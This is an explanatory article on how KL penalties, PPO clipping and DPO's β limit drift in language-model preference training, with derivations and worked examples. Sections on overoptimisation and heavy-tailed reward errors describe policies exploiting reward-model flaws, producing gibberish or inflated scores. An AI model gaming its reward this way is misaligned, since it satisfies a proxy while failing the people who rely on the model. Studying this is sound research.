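# The KL penalty and clipping in PPO, and the β parameter in DPO

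## How preference training works and where drift comes from

Preference training is a stage in building a language model that begins once the model can write fluent text. People compare responses that the model has written, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. If the model moves too far from where it started, it can end up writing text that scores highly but that nobody would want to read. The common methods therefore limit this drift.

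Pipelines built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, limit drift in two ways. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model departs from a frozen earlier copy of itself. A clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction within one round of updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reinforcement learning and trains directly on the comparisons with one loss function, in which a number called β sets how strongly the model is tied to the frozen copy. β may not be the only setting that matters in DPO, because it comes from the weight on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and may not work the same way in a different kind of training.

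### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is usually very small, so people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For example, a response of four tokens, each with probability 1/2, has probability 1/16 and log-probability −2.77. A policy in reinforcement learning is a distribution over possible actions, and from here on "the policy" means the language model in training.

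OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented example of the pipeline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' outputs. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

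The comparisons then have to become a number that an algorithm can maximise. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each response a score r, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The reward model that produces the scores is itself a language model, usually the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For each comparison its training loss is

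loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Gradient descent on many thousands of pairs of responses pushes the scores into an order that matches the labellers' choices.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, and the derivation of DPO relies on the same cancellation. The scores used to train the policy are estimates, and they are only as good as the human judgements behind them. The labellers in that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

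### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished response, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels in this step.

A single score for a whole response doesn't show which tokens may have helped and which may have hurt. PPO handles this with another network, the value function, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the change in predicted reward when that token is added. If the value function predicts a reward of 0.4 partway through a response and 0.7 after the next token, that token has an advantage of about 0.3, ignoring the KL penalty. An update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers it for those with negative advantage.

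Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates on each batch of responses before discarding it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used batches of 1,024 responses and four updates per batch for their text-continuation tasks. Each run used two million responses, or nearly 2,000 batches and nearly 8,000 updates.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

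A PPO run involves three versions of the language model. The policy is the version being trained. The sampling policy is the policy as it was when it generated the current batch. The reference policy is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began, usually the SFT model.

| Model | When it changes | Limit measured against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | At every update | None; both limits restrain this model |
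| Sampling policy | Once per batch, when the latest policy takes over | The clip |
| Reference policy | Never | The KL penalty |

At the first update on a batch, the policy and the sampling policy are identical. By the fourth, the policy has already been updated three times, and the batch no longer represents what the policy would now write. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. PPO also clips this ratio, so that once it is more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

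PPO's clip measures change from the policy that sampled the current batch, so its reference point resets with each new batch. With ε at 0.2, a token's probability can rise by a fifth in every batch without being clipped, and ten such increases multiply it by about six. The clip therefore limits the pace of change, while the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point over 2,000 batches.

The names in code make the confusion worse. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reward model, the reference and the value function. The count leaves out the sampling policy because it doesn't have to be stored as a separate model. *Lecture 3* of the accompanying course explains that in some implementations the "old logprobs" are numbers saved when the policy generated the text, and no separate copy of the model is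 kept. The reference, by contrast, is a full network that takes up memory.

### How to measure drift

Drift means the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the policy from the reference. To get it, take responses that the policy writes, subtract each one's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy, and average:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], over responses y drawn from the policy π

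Here x is the prompt and π_ref is the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose only two tokens, "yes" and "no", can follow a prompt. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. The log-ratio for "no" is negative because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does, but the average over both tokens is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The divergence also depends on direction, and inverting the ratios and averaging over the reference's probabilities instead of the policy's gives 0.511 nats.

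The drift at each token adds up over a response. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write cheerful continuations of 24 tokens, and steered the total drift to 10 nats. That averages about 0.42 nats per token, slightly more than the shift in the yes/no example. A typical continuation from the trained model was e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely under that model as under the original.

### Why models drift, and why they should

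A reward model's score does not measure how far the policy has moved from the model that training started from. Each update makes high-scoring text more likely, but the scores are reliable only for text similar to the reward model's training data. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons in that data involved outputs of the supervised models. As the policy moves away from those models, the reward model has to extrapolate, and optimising for high scores tends to favour text that it scores too highly.

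Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model without a KL penalty, using a positive-sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. The model continued unrelated passages of fiction with the same text: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. It was built to detect sentiment and did not check grammar. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, though it was more varied. In these tasks, the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so that the reward could be about style alone.

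The KL penalty keeps text close to the reference model's, but it doesn't ensure that the text is good. The same team once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, while the training still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only those, in fluent English, even when the prompt was innocent.

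Learned reward models fail more gradually. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarisation policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalties. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. They liked them less after further optimisation, though the reward model predicted otherwise, and under the heaviest optimisation its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This effect is called overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) also found that preference training made their models worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

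Some drift is necessary, because a policy with zero drift is still the reference and the human comparisons have had no effect on it. In the sentiment task, the tuned model drifted 10 nats, and labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. In a companion task on vivid description, the tuned model drifted 6 nats and was preferred 86% of the time. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest supervised model, the same kind of model that serves as the reference, about 73% of the time. The practical problem is how much drift to allow and of what kind. A single KL figure measures only the amount, so two policies can both be 10 nats from the reference while one writes better answers and the other writes flattery.

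### A short history

The KL penalty against a frozen copy of the model is older than preference training. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to teach rules of music theory to a recurrent network that composed melodies, while penalising the network's KL divergence from a fixed copy of itself. It applied the same method to a network that generated molecules. The objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the divergence. Multiplying this by c gives the reward minus c times the divergence, so c plays the same role as β in later papers. *Sequence Tutor* used algorithms related to Q-learning rather than PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined a pretrained language model (a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters), a reward model fitted to human choices, PPO and the KL penalty. Stiennon and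 colleagues, and then Ouyang and colleagues, applied this method to larger models and broader tasks. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023.

Since then, much reinforcement learning on language models has moved to verifiable rewards, where a check on a mathematical answer or a piece of code replaces the learned reward model. The algorithms are the same, but Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common, with many reasoning projects turning them off. He attributes this to a true check leaving less to exploit than a learned proxy does. That seems right, though incomplete, and it implies that the need for a KL penalty depends on the quality of the reward.

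### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence about these settings comes from derivations, controlled experiments, reproductions and the values that developers publish, and each kind has different weaknesses. A derivation gives the exact consequence of a loss function, but often for a policy that has reached the optimum, and real runs may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible reward at a given drift for their sentiment classifier. After two million responses, PPO was still clearly below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

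An experiment that changes one setting and holds the rest fixed can show cause and effect if the effect is larger than the random variation between runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, so they adjusted the coefficient during training to reach a target amount of drift. One run at each of two values of β may therefore be weak evidence of β's effect.

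Reproductions by other teams test whether a result holds with new code and new data, and they tend to reveal details that the original paper left out. When a reproduction gets a different result, the cause can be hard to identify because many other things also differ. Published settings show what researchers used in practice. For example, Ziegler and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with the same method and base model. This shows that one value did not suit both tasks in their experiments, but not how much worse the runs would have gone if the values had been swapped.

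## What the mathematics says about the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, PPO maximises the reward model's score minus a charge for departing from the reference. For a prompt x and a response y, the penalised reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where β is the KL coefficient. If a response is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, its log-ratio is 3.0, and at β = 0.1 it loses 0.3 of its reward. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the drift, so training trades expected score against β times the drift. This trade has an exact solution, and much of what β does follows from it.

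### Spreading the penalty over tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Implementations can therefore subtract each token's share of the penalty at that token, and add the reward model's score at the last one. Here is a response of four tokens with β = 0.1 and a score of 1.5:

| Token | Log-ratio | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | | −0.05 |
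| 2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | | +0.02 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| Total | 1.4 | −0.14 | 1.5 | 1.36 |

The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does. An early token can also lead to later tokens that are unlikely under the reference, so its advantage must account for later penalties as well as the final score.

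The score arrives once, however long the response is, while the penalty grows with every token. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, a drift of 10 nats over 24 tokens would cost 1 unit of reward at β = 0.1. The same shift per token over 240 tokens comes to 100 nats and costs 10 units. A β that suits short continuations may therefore be far too strict for long answers. (How to estimate the KL term from samples, and whether to put it in the reward or in the loss, are separate choices that later experiments compare.)

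### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is the average penalised reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The reward r(y) is equal to β log exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this puts everything inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1 over all responses. They add up to some other number, Z, so dividing each by Z gives a proper distribution, π*:

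Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

β log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence from π* is smallest only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. It gives each response its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity and notes that it requires Z to be finite. The result is older than language-model training, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces it to reinforcement learning papers from 2010 onwards. DPO's derivation starts from the formula for π*.

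Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing each product by their total, 2.154, gives the second row below.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
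|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.06 and a KL penalty of 0.30, so its objective value is log Z, or about 0.77 when computed from unrounded figures. The untrained reference has a value of 0.50. A policy that always wrote the third response would have a value of 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, so at this β, not training at all is better than always giving the highest-reward response. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence from the reference is close to its limit of log 10 = 2.30 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always writes a response with reference probability 0.1. Reducing β further can't raise it above that limit.

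The formula describes the policy that perfect training would reach if the network could represent π* exactly. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that policy for their sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). For larger drifts from the original model, they couldn't draw enough samples, because the continuations that have most of the probability under π* are very rare in the original model's output.

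### β depends on the scale of the reward

The optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, r/β. If the three rewards were 0, 2 and 4, the optimum at β = 1 would be the one the table gives for β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies every term and Z by the same factor. A published β is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the spread of the rewards.

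Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. At that scale, with β = 0.1, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another to the same prompt, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the better one over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. If the same rewards were scaled to have a standard deviation of 3, β would have to be 0.3 to give the same optimal policy.

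Normalising only partly solves the problem. The variance is calculated across all prompts, so on a prompt where every response scores about the same, the optimum stays close to the reference. Even without normalisation, a reward model's scores have a scale, because the Bradley–Terry model ties the gap between two responses' scores to the probability that one is preferred to the other. But an overconfident reward model gives larger gaps than the human choices justify, which has the same effect on the optimum as a smaller β.

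### The optimum as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the optimum is the posterior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence, so a small β means treating the scores as strong evidence.

If no reward is above zero, exp(r/β) is between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a response's chance of passing a test. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example meets this condition without changing the optimum, and at β = 1 the three responses then pass with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If someone draws responses from the reference and discards the ones that fail, about 29% remain, and they follow the optimum, with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.1, only the third response has a real chance of passing. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which the reward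 is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The optimum at β = 1 is then the reference's distribution of text, given that the text is inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues mainly argue that maximising reward alone is the wrong goal for a language model. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect and training has explored every possible response. With the penalty, the goal is to match a target distribution, π*, and a run can fail either because π* is itself bad or because training doesn't reach it. They acknowledge that their interpretation offers little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't explain the relation between reward and drift that other researchers have measured.

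Ziegler and colleagues had given the penalty more practical purposes. Besides keeping the text coherent, it serves as a bonus for randomness and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes an identity that accounts for the coherence and the randomness:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y), over responses y drawn from π

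The entropy term favours variety, and the other term favours text that is likely under the reference. This helps explain why Ziegler and colleagues got varied gibberish when they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, because they kept the entropy term and dropped the other.

The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, because the formula doesn't include the reward model's accuracy. A given log-ratio receives the same penalty whether the reward model's score is right or wrong, so the penalty protects against errors only to the extent that they grow with distance from the reference policy.

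### Adjusting β to reach a target drift

For a given reward function, each β has one optimum and therefore one drift. In practice, the drift in Ziegler and colleagues' runs also varied with the seed, which made the models hard to compare. The likely reasons are that the runs stopped at different distances from the optimum, or that the seed also changed the reward model. Their controller adjusts β towards a target drift:

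e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured drift is 15 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to the limit of 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. If the measured drift is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls to 0.099. No step changes β by more than 2%, which stops one noisy measurement from upsetting the run. Doubling β at that maximum rate takes about 35 steps.

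The controller also adjusts β for the scale of the reward. In the three-response example, a target of 1.06 nats leads to β = 0.5. If the rewards are doubled, the same target leads to β = 1 and the same policy. A KL target can therefore carry over between reward models where a fixed β can't, though it still depends on the length of the responses.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

How well the penalty protects against a faulty reward depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward model's score as a response's true quality plus an error. They prove that if the scores have a heavy tail under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality has a light tail, these policies are hardly better than the reference.

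A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The proof uses a policy that produces responses scoring above t slightly more often and is otherwise almost unchanged. The table gives the drift for two such policies, each of which raises the average score by about 10 units or more.

| Chance of a score above t under the reference | Policy scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses | Policy scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses |
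|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.002 nats |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reduce its drift by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors. This doesn't work with the light tail, because extreme responses become rarer under the reference as fast as their scores rise. In the heavy-tailed case, Z is also infinite for every β, so the closed-form optimum is undefined and there is no best policy for training to approach.

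Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If quality and error are independent and have light tails, and quality has no upper bound, then the optimum's true quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Independence matters because it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, which selects responses by score alone, the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. The highest scores then go to middling responses that the reward model overrates, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve true quality.

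To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so there may be others that inflate the score more. The results still suggest that heavy tails don't cause overoptimisation in ordinary reward models, and the researchers suspect that dependence between error and quality does.

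The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both grow. They worry more about controllers that hold drift at a fixed target. When drift is fixed and the score is already high, a policy can raise its score further by making its exploits more extreme and letting ordinary quality decline. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

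One remedy is to bound the reward, which rules out a heavy tail but can discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that no longer takes account of very large gains and losses. Another is to replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses and so depends on the square of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. The heavy-tailed policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses has a drift of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In general, the gain in average score can't exceed the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the score under the reference. If that variance is finite, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence can't have an arbitrarily high average score. The bound doesn't apply to true quality, so the policy can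 still exploit ordinary errors in the score while staying within the bound.

### Does the penalty cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a model's output, as when a policy gives one good answer and never any of the others. Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the protection against it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at common settings the penalised objective itself leads there. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, compares the probabilities of two responses a and b under the optimum. Z cancels:

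log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

If two responses are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e^100 times as likely, or about 3 × 10^43. If they have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference, whatever β is. Equal rewards are common when rewards are verifiable, since every correct answer usually gets a reward of 1, so changing β can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

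When responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one is most likely. In the three-response example, the first response is most likely for β above 1.44, the second for β between 0.91 and 1.44, and the third for β below 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted such a switch at β ≈ 0.132 in a small simulation, and the two peaks switched order between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. It argues that if every response has some probability under the reference, every response keeps some under the optimum. This is true, but a response with a probability of about 10^−43 will never turn up in practice. The two papers define collapse differently. For GX-Chen and colleagues, a policy has collapsed if any high-reward response lacks high probability,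 which is closer to what a user would notice.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. The usual penalty is a reverse KL, with the policy first and the reference second. In Lambert's textbook account, minimising a reverse KL favours settling on one peak of the target, while minimising a forward KL, with the order swapped, favours covering them all. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, likewise attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL between the policy and its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting simple shapes, such as one bell curve to two peaks, and that a flexible model can match both peaks with either divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty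 only counteracts.

These accounts can be reconciled because they concern different stages. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a target that already has little variety, while Kruszewski and colleagues describe how training can miss part of a varied target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reverse KL, but specifically collapse under misspecification.

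An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the training process, as well as the target, contributes to the collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, most often 1, which the original model favoured. But when the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. These runs therefore lost more variety than they would have at the optimum, unless the original model almost never wrote the number they dropped.

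Their remedy changes the reward. They set a reward threshold for good responses and use the good response with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every other good response then gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the anchor under the reference. In the three-response example with a threshold of 1 and β = 1, the second response is the anchor, and the third gets a reward of 1 + log 3 = 2.10. Both end up with a probability of 0.37. With this change, many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task gave the two answers almost equally often. But the method ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so it suits tasks where good answers are about equally good.

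Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead propose changing the divergence, and argue that a better choice can preserve diversity in training with verifiable rewards. The mathematics gives this limited support. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1 in the three-response example, this leaves about 3% on each of the two lower-scoring responses, where the usual penalty leaves almost nothing. However, responses with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio, so in theory this change doesn't raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

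### Responses that are rare under the reference

The optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities, so any response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimum. Language models rarely give a sequence a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit affects responses that the reference makes very unlikely. *SAGE* (2026) argues that training with verifiable rewards neglects correct solutions that were very unlikely under the reference, because it multiplies the reference's probabilities.

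With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect is easy to calculate. If the reference answers correctly with probability q, the optimum answers correctly with probability

q e^(1/β) / (q e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

At β = 0.1, accuracy rises to 99.6% on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, but only to about 2% on one it solves once in a million attempts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with either the reverse or the forward KL penalty, accuracy never reaches 100% for any β above zero if the reference model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

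Training is more limited in practice than in the formula because the policy learns only from responses it generates. If only one in a million of those responses is correct, a training run may never produce one to reward. Lowering β raises the maximum possible accuracy, but the policy still has to generate a correct answer before it can learn from it.

A reference can also be too narrow for stable training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this outside language models, with a reference policy fitted to demonstrations. The experiment fixed the policy's average behaviour at 60% of the best achievable performance and varied only its spread. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. A reference language model that is nearly certain of its next token may cause a similar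 problem, because even a modest shift to another token produces a very large log-ratio.

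## What the mathematics says about PPO clipping

PPO reuses each batch for several updates, so its data grow stale. The basic policy-gradient update raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is correct only for the policy that generated the tokens. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeating this update on the same data often changes the policy destructively. PPO therefore starts from an objective that weights each advantage by the probability ratio, ρ:

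surrogate objective = average of ρ × A, where ρ = π(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

A is the token's advantage, π_old is the sampling policy, and the context is the prompt plus the response so far. The ratio corrects for the change in the token's own probability but not for the change in how often its context occurs. If the policy now begins more answers with "No", the batch has too few continuations of "No", and reweighting each later token by its own ratio doesn't fix that. The surrogate therefore has the right gradient when the policy equals the sampling policy, but becomes less reliable as the two diverge. It also has no built-in stopping point, because a token with a positive advantage adds more to the objective as its ratio rises.

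### TRPO's constraint

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limits how far the policy can move from the sampling policy on each batch. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove that

true performance ≥ surrogate estimate − C × (largest KL divergence in any context)

where C = 4γ × (largest advantage) / (1 − γ)², and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A policy that maximises the right-hand side can't be worse than the sampling policy. But at γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the guaranteed steps are tiny. TRPO drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit:

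average KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ δ

The researchers used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. TRPO learned to make simulated robots hop and walk forwards, while a comparison method with a fixed penalty coefficient, tuned for each task, never did. But TRPO needs second-order calculations, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues say it doesn't work with dropout or when the policy and value function share parameters.

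The guarantee is weaker still for language models because, as Lambert notes, training them normally uses γ = 1, which makes C infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for responses of at most T tokens that subtracts 2 × (largest reward) × T(T − 1) × D². D is the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities) in any context. For 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and a distance of 0.01 at each token, the bound subtracts about 200, and the paper's tighter version subtracts 40. Since average reward can't change by more than 2, neither version guarantees anything at that step size. The theory explains why small steps are safer, but developers can't use it to decide how large a step to allow.

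### The clipped objective

PPO replaces the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle:

objective for one token = min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function returns ρ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer limit otherwise. With ε = 0.2, there are four cases:

| Advantage | Probability ratio | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
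| Positive | Up to 1.2 | ρ × A | Raises the token's probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2 × A, a constant | None |
| Negative | 0.8 or higher | ρ × A | Lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8 × A, a constant | None |

A token's gradient vanishes only when its ratio has passed the clipping limit in the direction that its advantage favours. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the gradient. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1, but updates aimed at other tokens have reduced its ratio to 0.7. Clipping alone would replace the ratio with the lower limit, 0.8, which is a constant and has no gradient. The minimum is 0.7, so the gradient remains and the next update raises the token's probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that PPO performed extremely badly without the minimum.

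Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, its objective is also never higher than the unclipped one. Clipping limits how much a change in the probability ratio can raise the objective, but not how much it can lower it. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 contributes −10, however small ε is.

### What a clip range of 0.2 allows

The clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so the absolute change it allows depends on where the token starts:

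| Probability under the sampling policy | Reward for lowering it stops at | Reward for raising it stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.00012 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | No limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is above 1 |

Any token that starts above 0.83 has no upper limit in practice.

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping rule suits language models badly because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. In one of their examples, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far beyond the clipping limit, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. In the other, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, so the change isn't clipped, although 19% of the probability has moved. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, TRPO's KL divergence limit of 0.01 nats would instead allow the first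 change, at 0.0095 nats, and rule out the second, at 0.18 nats.

The mismatch arises because the clip checks |ρ − 1| only for the sampled token, while total variation distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all the tokens that the sampling policy might have written. In the rare-token example, the true distance is about 0.01. Estimating it as half of |ρ − 1| for one sampled token gives 49.5 for the rare token, which is drawn about once in 10,000 times, and about 0.005 for any other token. The clip is therefore a poor measure of how much the policy has changed at a single token position, but only experiments can show whether a different rule trains better models.

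### Why the clip is idle on the first update

At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient equals that of the unclipped surrogate. Clipping also can't limit the size of this step, because it acts only on ratios that have already moved away from 1. The learning rate and any separate cap on gradients determine how far the first update goes.

The clip therefore has almost no effect when each batch gets only one update, whatever the value of ε. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, the publisher's overview of Lambert's chapter, says that one update per batch is typical of language-model training and that the KL penalty is then the main constraint on the policy. Lambert says that one to four updates per batch are common. Ziegler and colleagues used four, so the clip could affect at most three of the updates on each batch.

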